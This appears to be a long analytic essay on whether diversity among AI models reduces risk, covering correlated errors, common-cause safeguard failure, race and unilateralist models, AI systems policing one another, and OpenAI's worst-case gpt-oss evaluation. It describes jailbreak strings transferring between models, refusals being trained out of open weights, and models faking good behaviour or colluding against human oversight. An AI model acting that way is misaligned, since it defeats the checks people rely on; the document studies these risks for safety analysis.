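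This matters for safety because developers increasingly use AI models to check other AI models. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key, and the markers favored models that made mistakes like their own. A large model from the Chinese Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. The bias remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, but was weaker in larger markers.

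The models in both studies date from early 2025 or before and are much weaker than today's, so the exact figures are out of date. A recent follow-up, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), suggests that the problem persists. It compares general language models with cheaper "decision models" from two vendors at grading work against written criteria. The two kinds of judge made correlated errors, even when the testers used each vendor's more powerful version. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Two decision models are a small sample, and unstated conventions among the human graders may explain part of the overlap.

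### Descendants of one open model

If a thousand companies fine-tune Kimi, their models could still be quite different from one another. No study measures exactly how different, but several measure something similar.

The Hugging Face data include many models that individuals fine-tuned from someone else's. Kim and colleagues estimated how much a shared company and a shared architecture (the design of the network) add to agreement on errors. An otherwise average pair with different companies and architectures gave the same wrong answer to about 40 per cent of the questions both got wrong. Sharing both raised this to about 54 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. About two-thirds of the agreement above chance therefore remained between models that shared neither a company nor an architecture.

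Shared architecture is only a rough guide to whether models are related, since two teams can train the same design from scratch on different data. Models that do share a lineage can be far more alike. A Llama model that handles images and a related text-only Llama model gave the same wrong answer on 97 per cent of the questions that both missed. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9 per cent of their joint errors, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A buyer who had chosen them as each other's backup would in effect have had the same model twice, at least on this test.

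Fine-tuning can also make separately trained models more alike. Goel and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Before tuning, a Falcon model from Abu Dhabi had a similarity of 0.04 to a Llama model and 0.02 to one from the French company Mistral. After tuning, the similarities rose to 0.17 and 0.16. They suggest that developers tune on similar sets of instructions. If so, part of the monoculture comes from industry habits unrelated to who owns the weights.

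They concluded that architecture probably matters less than training data and tuning, but their figures don't clearly support this. A Falcon model with an unusual architecture, Mamba, had a similarity of only about 0.07 to the tuned Llama model, against 0.17 for the ordinary Falcon model. The gap looks like a large effect of architecture, but it comes from a single Mamba model, whose training may also have differed.

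Exam results are weak evidence about attacks, where an opponent searches for an input that breaks the system. The best hint is that attack strings from Zou, Wang and colleagues worked far better on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2. One of the open models they used, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may be why GPT-3.5 shared its weaknesses. If so, distillation can pass on a flaw even when the models share no weights. Claude 2's resistance is a point in favour of having diverse models.

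### Splitting one dataset among many models

All of these studies observed existing models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, created diversity on purpose and varied the amount. They studied what happens when AI models train on AI-written text. A model that learns from its own output loses information in every round and gradually gets worse, and this could happen on a large scale as AI text fills the internet.

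Hodel and West began with identical copies of a small language model, in groups of 1, 2, 4 or 16. They divided the same set of Wikipedia text among the copies in each group, so each copy trained on a different part and every group used the same total amount of data. Each copy then generated new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled each group's text, then divided it equally among the copies for the next round of training. After every round, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text that the models had not trained on.

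At the start the single model did best, since it had seen the most real text. It stayed ahead on average over the first two or three rounds, depending on the model family, and then deteriorated quickly. Over ten rounds, four models did best in both families. With a model almost three times the size, sixteen did best, the most that Hodel and West tried. Replacing a tenth of the artificial text with real text in each round made little difference to the best number of models.

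The copies all started from the same weights, and training them on different data was enough to make them useful to one another. This is the most encouraging result for people who want to diversify by fine-tuning open models.

The experiment measured only average quality, though, and a group of models can have good average quality while all of them fail on the same dangerous request. Part of the benefit also came from giving each model less of the degraded text rather than from diversity, although Hodel and West's checks suggest that this cannot explain the whole result. Their models were also probably about ten thousand times smaller than the leading ones.

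### Why more safeguards may not help

Differences in how models fail are useful in practice when people rely on several safeguards at once. Suppose a laboratory protects a dangerous model with three safeguards, and each fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1 per cent of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that 30 per cent of each safeguard's failures come from one cause that disables all the safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. This occurs in 3 per cent of cases (30 per cent of 10 per cent). The remaining failures are independent, so they rarely coincide and add only about 0.04 percentage points.

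| Number of safeguards | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if 30% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.04% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.00% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 3.00% |

The chance that three safeguards fail together is thus 30 times the figure from simple multiplication, and adding a fourth lowers it only from 3.04 to 3.003 per cent. Cutting the shared fraction from 30 to 15 per cent instead would lower it to about 1.6 per cent. Once there are two or three safeguards, it is better to spend money on making them different than on adding more. The 30 per cent is only an illustration, since none of these experiments measured the shared fraction for real safeguards.

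Failures can have a common cause even without a shared bug or supplier, because some tasks are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same software. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Two research groups repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI coding agents and also found substantial common failure.

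Ghanem applies the idea to a pair of AI systems, one that writes code and one that checks it. The chance that a flaw gets past both is

average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the two systems struggle with the same tasks. Suppose the writer makes a flaw in 10 per cent of tasks and the checker misses 10 per cent of flaws. If these are independent, 1 per cent of tasks end with an undetected flaw. But suppose that one task in ten is hard, that both rates are 55 per cent on hard tasks, and that both are 5 per cent on the rest. The averages are still 10 per cent, yet 3.25 per cent of tasks now end with an undetected flaw. If the two systems learned from the same data, they will probably find the same tasks hard, which increases the covariance.

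*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, models a population of AI agents in finance that all depend on one foundation model. It finds the same floor, with some risk that does not average out however many agents there are. If there is a deliberate attacker, this risk can even rise with the number of agents, because one successful exploit then works in more places. The paper's parameters are illustrative too, so it supports the general argument but not any particular estimate of the floor's size.

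Communication between models can make their errors more correlated. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns of agents that reinforce one another's errors when they should be judging independently. An organisation that wants a second opinion from a different model should therefore get it before showing that model the first one's answer.

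### Whether safety methods fail together

Many companies could build different models and still make them safe in the same way. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether the main safety methods have the same weaknesses. They considered seven methods:

- Human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the better-rated ones.
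- AI feedback, in which another model does the rating according to written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.
- Debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering, in which developers find and adjust the internal patterns that stand for concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
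- Iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into parts for weaker models and then trains a stronger model on the combined results.

They then judged which of seven conditions could make each method fail. The table leaves out three combinations that they marked as unclear.

| Condition | Methods that could fail |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to bear the cost | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
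| Abilities grow very fast or very far | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early on to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| Models collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Narrow training causes misbehaviour on unrelated subjects | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
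| Checking work is about as hard as doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

The three cheapest methods to adopt, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, have almost identical weaknesses. A laboratory that combines all three gets little more protection against these conditions than it would from one. Dung and Mai think debate and representation engineering would make a better pair, because they share only the last weakness in the table. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or whether the two can be combined in a leading model.

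This analysis collects opinions about possible failures, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It contains no measured rates, so we can't use it to estimate the shared fraction in the calculation above. It is also inconsistent in places. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as free of the risks from faked good behaviour and collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. The main finding doesn't depend on such details. The cheap methods all adjust a pre-trained network by rewarding or imitating good answers, so they are unlikely to fail independently.

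The number of builders can therefore overstate the safety benefit of open diversification. A hundred companies that all train their models with human feedback share one safety method. If good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations, it could break down in all of their models. If one system then escaped control, the others that people hoped to use against it might be unreliable for the same reason.

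### What partial diversity is worth

Correlated errors are a reason to expect less from diversity, but they don't make a monoculture safer, so defenders of open access can still argue that some diversity is better than none. The figures support them. Even with a shared cause behind 30 per cent of failures, three safeguards cut the risk from 10 per cent to 3 per cent. In the hiring simulation, a mix of models cut the share of applicants with no interview from 75 per cent to about 20 per cent.

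Differences between models also help when one model trains another. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model improved most where its weaker supervisor made different mistakes from its own, even after adjusting for the gap in accuracy. If developers come to depend on AI supervisors, having models that know different things could be valuable.

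Defenders of open access also point out that closed markets are uniform. The Helm figures support this too, because they include closed models from several companies, and when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Keeping weights secret did not make models fail independently. It also made their shared errors harder to study, because Kim and colleagues could look up the size and architecture of each model on Hugging Face but not of many models on Helm.

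Using models that fail in different ways justifies only a limited loss of accuracy. When the same researchers simulated a job market, firms hired the best people by using the newest models, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of a random mix. A hospital that replaced its best diagnostic model with a worse one just because it was different could easily harm more patients. It would usually do better to keep the strong model and add a different one as a check.

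The reply that diversity lowers risk is sound for dangers that become catastrophic only if several systems fail together. It does not hold where one failure anywhere is enough, since more systems then mean more chances of disaster. It is also an argument for diversity in general, so it supports releasing weights only if the releases produce models that differ, and most of the evidence for that is weak.

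### Access that would make models differ

A company that fine-tunes an open model inherits everything the original learned, including mistakes that nobody has found yet and that the company cannot easily find itself. It can add different data, and the Wikipedia experiment suggests that this helps somewhat.

According to Ghanem, two AI systems can share training data, ancestry, training methods and vendor, surrounding tools, the method of checking, and the standard the check uses. Buying from a second vendor changes only some of these. Two vendors may still have trained on the same public text and code, and may have distilled their models from the same teacher model.

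Access to training data would therefore do more than access to weights, but only if the data differ. If everyone trains on one excellent public dataset, the result may be another monoculture, this time of data. LAION's dataset could have had this effect if its plan for a single public centre had succeeded. Hodel and West suggest subsidies for specialised models that use less common data and serve communities that mainstream models serve poorly. National archives and hospital networks have such data, but much of it is private, and releasing it publicly would destroy both the privacy and the advantage of having different data.

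Openness about training methods also has mixed effects. Published recipes helped the makers of Apertus, but they encourage everyone to copy the one that works. Instruction tuning is a good place to start diversifying models, because models become more similar after it and it costs far less than training from scratch. A funder could pay teams to write their own instructions instead of reusing popular sets, and to try different safety methods.

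Hardware is probably the scarcest resource for training a model from scratch. Without it, a team with its own data and ideas still has to start from someone else's weights. Time on a public supercomputer would remove that obstacle, provided the operators divide it among several teams.

Non-AI methods provide some of the most different checks. Ghanem points to conventional programs that scan code for known types of flaw, and to mathematical proofs that software meets its specification. These methods don't learn from the same data as the model they check, so they need not miss the same flaws. However, they cover only certain kinds of fault and cannot detect errors in the specification itself.

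A buyer can test for the difference, whatever its source. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a checker misses flaws in the system it is meant to check with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. If the two rates are equal, the systems are independent for that kind of flaw. If the checker misses flaws in that system three times as often, it is a poor choice for checking it, however well it scores on its own.

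## Models of racing and of lone actors: what more builders do to the odds

A second AI system that fails in different ways can catch the first one's mistakes, but only if somebody has time to check and the first mistake is not already a disaster. Theorists who worry about wider access mostly doubt that these conditions will hold. Their case rests largely on three papers that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote or co-wrote: an essay on openness, a model of a race between AI teams, and an analysis of what happens when any one of many people can act alone. None of the papers contains data on real AI projects.

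### Openness and the leader's spare time

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) defines openness as promptly releasing source code and platforms and freely publishing algorithms and scientific ideas. The definition leaves out trained weights, but much of the paper's argument also applies to them. Some of it is stronger for weights, because a rival who downloads them skips the training run as well as the research.

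In the short term, he thought almost any increase in openness was good, because software costs almost nothing to copy and more people could use it. Over a period long enough for new research, the effects are less clear, since a rule that forces companies to share may give them less reason to invest. He still expected faster progress to do more good than harm over that period.

His long-term analysis concerns AI at or above human level, where he saw two main problems: getting the systems to do what their designers intend (the control problem), and getting the people who have them to use them for the common good. Openness makes the control problem harder mainly by shrinking the leading team's head start. If every team has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, and more of them end up near the front.

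Suppose that developers can build some vital safety mechanism only after the rest of the system works, and that it takes them six months. A developer who is a year ahead can stop and do the work. One who is two months ahead would hand the lead to somebody less careful. The more close rivals there are, the likelier it is that at least one will go on without safeguards. The current gap of about three months between the best public closed and open-weight models is roughly half the time Bostrom's example needs. (The comparison is rough, since most people who download weights could not afford to continue the race from there.)

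A short lead also rules out safety measures that make a system perform worse. If a safe version runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a long lead can choose it and stay ahead.

Bostrom also saw a benefit in close competition, which makes one developer less likely to get far enough ahead to keep the gains of advanced AI for itself. Elon Musk had given this as a reason for founding OpenAI.

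Who would gain instead depends on what is scarce. If algorithms are free and computing power is the limit, influence goes to those who can buy computers, mostly governments and rich companies. If only one more idea is needed, small groups gain, and Bostrom gives a simple formula for how much. Suppose a lone researcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding any particular idea in the time available, and a powerful AI needs three new ideas. Working in secret, the researcher has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding all three, while a group of ten has about a 28 per cent chance. If open publication has already supplied two of the ideas, the chances are 10 and 65 per cent, so the group's advantage drops from a factor of about 276 to less than seven. Leading training runs are so expensive that hardware looks like the tighter limit at present, so openness about ideas probably helps lone researchers less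 than the formula suggests.

Bostrom called his conclusions tentative. On balance, he thought closer competition would add to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin). He thought openness could help by letting outsiders work on safety, partly because developers fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities. He therefore supported openness about safety methods and a project's goals, but was much warier of openness about code and science. He also noted that someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to want a close race, since its benefits would probably come sooner and reach more of them.

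An essay from Chatham House, a British policy institute, cites Bostrom's paper to show that centralised control is dangerous, and argues that only decentralisation can reduce that danger. The citation is fair, but the essay draws on only half of the paper.

Bostrom also considered a compromise in which a developer stays open while AI is weak and closes later. Early openness adds little risk, because the ideas would have spread anyway by the time they became dangerous. But a developer who keeps the right to close has not committed to sharing anything that matters, so the compromise gives up much of the protection against dominance that openness offers.

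### A race in which care is a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already modeled the worry about short leads mathematically. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the first one matters. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

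When μ is large, skill counts for much more than cutting corners. The remaining parameter, enmity (e), measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At e = 0, a team is as happy with a rival's working AI as with its own, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that μ = 2 and e = 1. If all n teams have chosen the same safety level s and one team lowers its own by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point (1/μ). Winning is worth s to the team, so it gains s/2. The cut also makes its AI one point more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n.

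With two teams, the gain from cutting safety is s/2 and the loss is 1/2, so a team at full safety (s = 1) has no reason to cut. With five teams, the loss is only 1/5, so the teams keep cutting until s/2 falls to 1/5, at s = 0.4. This raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 60 per cent. Each team takes less care because its own care is less likely to decide the outcome, not because it has become more reckless by temperament.

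The general result for this case is s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1:

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
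| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

The danger usually rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, so a close rival forces it to take risks. This is the simplest form of Bostrom's point about the leader's spare time. It is also a reason against having laboratories publish what their models can do, which would otherwise help governments prepare.

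Extra teams can reduce the danger. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

Besides adding teams, openness may lower μ by evening out capabilities. For two teams with no information about capabilities, a fall in μ from 2 to 1 raises the risk from 0 to 50 per cent. Openness could also lower enmity, if developers come to believe that they will share in the benefits whoever wins. With five teams, public capabilities and μ = 2, halving e cuts the risk from 67 to 45 per cent, almost as low as the 42 per cent for two hostile teams. A supporter of openness can therefore accept the model and still argue that sharing makes the race less hostile. However, that argument needs a credible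 promise to share the final product, and releasing the weights of an older model does not amount to one.

These percentages are not forecasts, because real developers can't trade safety for speed at a fixed rate, and some safety work makes a product better. The second powerful AI might also matter nearly as much as the first. A thousand companies that fine-tune an open model would add few teams to the race, because hardly any of them could compete to build the most advanced system. The relevant count is the number of groups with the computing power to do so.

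Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams and getting all teams to agree to take more care than they would separately. A pause that every leading team observes is one such agreement, but a pause by a single team only takes the most cautious competitor out of the race.

### One optimist is enough

In the race model the danger comes from rivalry, but a group can do harm even if all its members want only the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered people who could each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each makes an honest estimate of the step's value and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, a single overestimate is enough for it to happen, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. For example, many people could have brought rabbits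 to Australia for hunting and had not, but in 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two, expecting little harm.

If each of n parties independently has a probability p of acting wrongly, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In one of their examples, each person has about a 16 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful step for a good one. With four people, the chance that somebody takes it is about 50 per cent. By the same arithmetic, if each party has a 1 per cent chance of a disastrous act, the chance of at least one such act is about 5 per cent for 5 parties, 39 per cent for 50 and 99 per cent for 500.

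The decision to release a model's weights closely fits the unilateralist's curse. If five laboratories have equally dangerous models and four keep theirs closed, the fifth can still expose everyone to the danger by releasing its own, even if it means well. Bostrom and colleagues found the problem milder for acts that people can undo, but nobody can recall weights once they are released.

They proposed that people who know others could act should demand stronger evidence before acting themselves. In one version of the model, a member of a group of four should go ahead only if the estimated benefit is at least as large as the typical error in the estimates. They also suggested that the group could vote or defer to an institution. In 1974 American biologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could settle the safety questions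 together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. This was much easier than a pause in AI would be, because it was short and involved a small field whose members knew one another.

Consulting more people adds risk when the information itself is dangerous. Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022), in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, argue for putting AI projects under the control of large voting communities, but concede that every voter who has to know about a dangerous technique is another person who might leak it. If each member of a committee of 50 has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 39 per cent, the same as before.

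The curse also applies in reverse when any one party can block something good, as with a treaty that takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it. If five states must all agree to a worthwhile pause and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the pause fails 41 per cent of the time. Supporters of a pause therefore have reason to avoid giving every state a veto.

One objection is that lone actors have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case a bias towards acting alone partly corrected the excess deference.

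Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the mathematics of the curse but thought institutions usually limit the damage. For example, a chemist can recommend a drug candidate with possible side effects for further testing because later trials exist to catch them. Armstrong expected the curse to matter most for rare extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and gave future AI as an example of all three.

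### What the formula leaves out

The 39 per cent figure depends on several assumptions, and the number of parties is not always the most important.

This risk model assumes that all parties are equally dangerous. Fifty parties that each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe carry about the same total risk, 5 per cent, as five parties with a 1 per cent chance each. A licensing scheme that cut each builder's chance tenfold would therefore offset a tenfold increase in the number of builders. Open release makes that reduction harder to achieve because nobody screens the people who download a model.

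It also assumes that one act is enough to cause a catastrophe. If two separate parties had to go wrong in the same period, the risk for 50 parties would fall from 39 to about 9 per cent.

If each of the 50 parties has an independent 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 39 per cent. If they all run the same model and the only danger is a flaw that has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in it, that chance falls to 1 per cent, but all 50 systems fail together when the flaw appears. The measured overlap in models' mistakes therefore lowers the risk only where a single failure would be catastrophic.

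The results depend most on the assumption that nobody can stop or repair the harm. If every other party instead has an independent 5 per cent chance of stopping a disastrous act before it becomes a catastrophe, extra parties bring extra defenders as well as extra dangers. The last column of the table also assumes that the defenders share a weakness, which lets 20 per cent of acts get past all of them.

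| Parties | No defence | Each other party has a 5% chance of stopping an act | Same, but 20% of acts get past everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| 20 | 18% | 7% | 10% |
| 50 | 39% | 4% | 12% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.6% | 19% |

With independent defenders, the risk rises, peaks at about 20 parties and then falls almost to nothing. This is the best theoretical case for open access, and it shows that the danger may be greatest when a moderate number of parties have the technology. But if the defenders share a weakness, the risk keeps rising with the number of parties, though more slowly than with no defence. The 5 and 20 per cent figures are invented, and nobody has measured either for AI.

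Whether defenders have such a chance depends on the technology. Bostrom gives the example of a microorganism that is cheap to engineer but too expensive to protect against. In a world with many independent powers, he expects somebody would eventually release it, by accident or on purpose. Defenders have a better chance with software because they can repair a flaw if they find it first.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why defenders may get that chance. As chips and algorithms improve, training a model of a given ability becomes cheaper. The cost of training one standard image classifier fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. More people can build a dangerous model each year, even if nobody releases weights. The same improvements let the richest developers build even more capable models, so they usually encounter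 new dangers first and can prepare defences before those dangers spread. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work in fields such as biotechnology, where attackers may have a great advantage even over defenders with better models.

On this view, the number of parties with dangerous abilities will grow under either strategy, and policy can mainly affect how fast. Releasing weights gives defenders less time to prepare, because others no longer have to pay to train the model themselves. A pause at the frontier also has a drawback, because it would keep defenders from getting stronger models while cheaper training continued to bring others up to the existing level.

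### Rival AI systems as police

Some writers expect AI systems to provide the defense. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023), a science-fiction writer trained in physics, complained that almost everyone imagines AI as a corporate slave, an ever-spreading blob or a single all-powerful machine. His WIRED article *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* argued that people have restrained the powerful only by setting them against one another in courts, markets, science and elections. Brin expected that soon only AI systems would be quick enough to catch other AI systems cheating, so he proposed rewarding them for reporting one another. He dismissed a moratorium because "bad guys" would ignore it.

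The scheme has demanding conditions. Each advanced system must be a separate individual with a registered identity, tied to a particular piece of hardware that others can check. Customers and other systems would refuse to deal with any system without a registered identity. The systems must also be roughly equal in strength.

Open weights provide neither condition. Anyone can copy a downloaded model without limit, alter it and run it under any name, which is close to the blob that Brin wanted to avoid. An AI's strength would depend on how much computing power its owner had. Brin also suggests rewarding informers with memory and processing power, which would make the successful ones stronger than the rest. His proposal supports a strict register of AI systems better than it supports free downloads.

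Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, also expects many systems, but his are services that each carry out limited tasks, such as translation, engineering design or developing new services. Together they could do everything a single superhuman agent could, while people keep control of the goals. Because the services are separate, they can compete and check one another's work. Drexler does not claim that this makes AI safe, and he lists help for "bad actors" among the remaining risks.

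Critics of both pictures reply that the systems might collude. If twenty AI systems far cleverer than any person could all do better by cooperating with one another than by obeying people, it is rash to assume that they wouldn't cooperate. Drexler thinks collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt. In a later online exchange, he pointed out that defectors make large human conspiracies difficult too, and that designers can make AI systems different enough for cooperation to break down.

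The formula for lone actors supports Drexler here, because a conspiracy fails if one member talks. If each of twenty systems independently has a 10 per cent chance of reporting a plot, the chance that at least one does is 88 per cent. If all twenty are copies that reason in the same way, it may be only 10 per cent. More systems also produce more false alarms. If each of the twenty independently raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, there will be at least one in 64 per cent of cases. Somebody therefore has to judge the accusations, and Brin leaves open how that would be done.

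More fundamentally, Bostrom argued that a balance between AI systems need not favour people, just as competition among modern humans did little for the other human species that once shared the planet. He compared one possible outcome to seventeenth-century Europe, with the AI systems as the great powers and people as small principalities looking for a strong protector. He also warned that open development might lead to a monoculture, in which every system has the same control flaw. If having several different systems would help, he added, a single developer might be better able to keep them equally strong, though its systems might also be more alike.

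The disagreement is partly about timing. Present systems can usefully check one another because their tasks are limited and people can compare their answers. The collusion argument is about systems that can model one another's behaviour much better than people can, and the success of these checks in present systems is little evidence that they would work in those more capable ones.

### Counting users for misuse and builders for loss of control

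For misuse, the parties in the formula are all the people who can use a model without supervision, and there may be millions of them. If each of a million users has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack, the chance of at least one attempt is 63 per cent. This assumes that users act independently, which is reasonable because would-be attackers have different motives and mostly don't know one another. Whether one attack is enough to cause a catastrophe depends on its type. A contagious organism could spread from a single release, but an attack on one company's computers is rarely a catastrophe. The race model barely applies to misuse, because a terrorist with a downloaded model is not trying to build the first superhuman AI.

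The race model suits loss of control, where the danger comes mainly from the few teams near the front and from how much care each can take without falling behind. The simple formula suits it badly because those teams use similar training methods, so one hidden flaw could affect them all. No one knows whether one escaped system would be enough to cause a catastrophe. That depends on whether other systems could contain it, which is what the dispute over collusion is about.

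An open release some months behind the frontier therefore increases the danger of misuse directly, by giving more people a model they could misuse. It increases the danger of losing control mostly by pushing the leading developers to hurry, and the strength of this effect depends on whether they see the open model as a threat to their business. A halt to frontier training would relieve that pressure but would not affect copies already in circulation.

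## OpenAI's test of its own open-weight model before release

How much an open release increases the risk of misuse depends on what attackers could do without it. In August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure that increase for gpt-oss, an open-weight model it was about to release. Its researchers made the most dangerous version they could and compared it with models that attackers could already use.

### Six questions about added danger

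The test was an attempt to estimate marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had turned that idea into six questions for anyone who says that open models make some kind of misuse worse:

1. What is the threat? The answer should name the attackers, their resources and their method, since a lone hacker and a state need different things from a model.
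2. How much of this harm would happen without open models?
3. What defences exist already? Email filters catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them.
4. What evidence shows that open models add to the danger? A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds little.
5. How easily could people defend against the addition, perhaps with the same models?
6. What is still uncertain, and what does the analysis assume?

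Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then run the result on a laptop.

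The first answer is less convincing now because models have become much better at finding flaws. But the sixth question required the researchers to state their assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, so readers can go back and check it.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the questions to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those six may still have been right about the harm, but they hadn't shown that open models increased it. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a broad consensus that openness should be judged by its marginal risk.

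The framework's creators listed its limits. It does not weigh risks against benefits, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. It also excludes AI takeover, so it does not address loss of control.

### Why OpenAI altered the model first

Developers of open-weight models had usually tested the version they planned to release, often by counting how many harmful requests it refused. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, pointed out that an attacker who has the weights can train the refusals away. One of their tests asked for long written answers about creating biological threats. The ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained the refusals away, it scored above their estimate of about 20 per cent for human experts.

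OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its abilities. The team then trained it further to make it better at biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI kept the altered weights to itself.

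OpenAI watches for severe risks in biology, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The team tested gpt-oss only in the first two areas because they thought it was far below a dangerous level in the third.

OpenAI compared its model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what attackers might get by tricking the public one. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", its label for a model that could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

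| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | 1 point higher | about equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | lower | slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers on biological threats | lower | no clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | lower | clearly higher |
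| Four outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit (average) | about equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking contests | lower | not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | both 0% | not compared |

In biology, gpt-oss matched or slightly exceeded the best open models. The extra training hardly improved its hacking. The model tended to fail for general reasons, such as abandoning a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 tries per problem to solve three-quarters of the professional-level contest problems. An attacker could make that many tries when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

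The team concluded that the marginal risk was small, and OpenAI released the model. OpenAI wanted to release it, so it was not the ideal judge of the model's safety, but it published enough detail for others to see the study's weaknesses. Some of these make gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. For instance, the rival open models did not get the same harmful training, so the study probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead over them. Other weaknesses make gpt-oss look safer than it was, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried to restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

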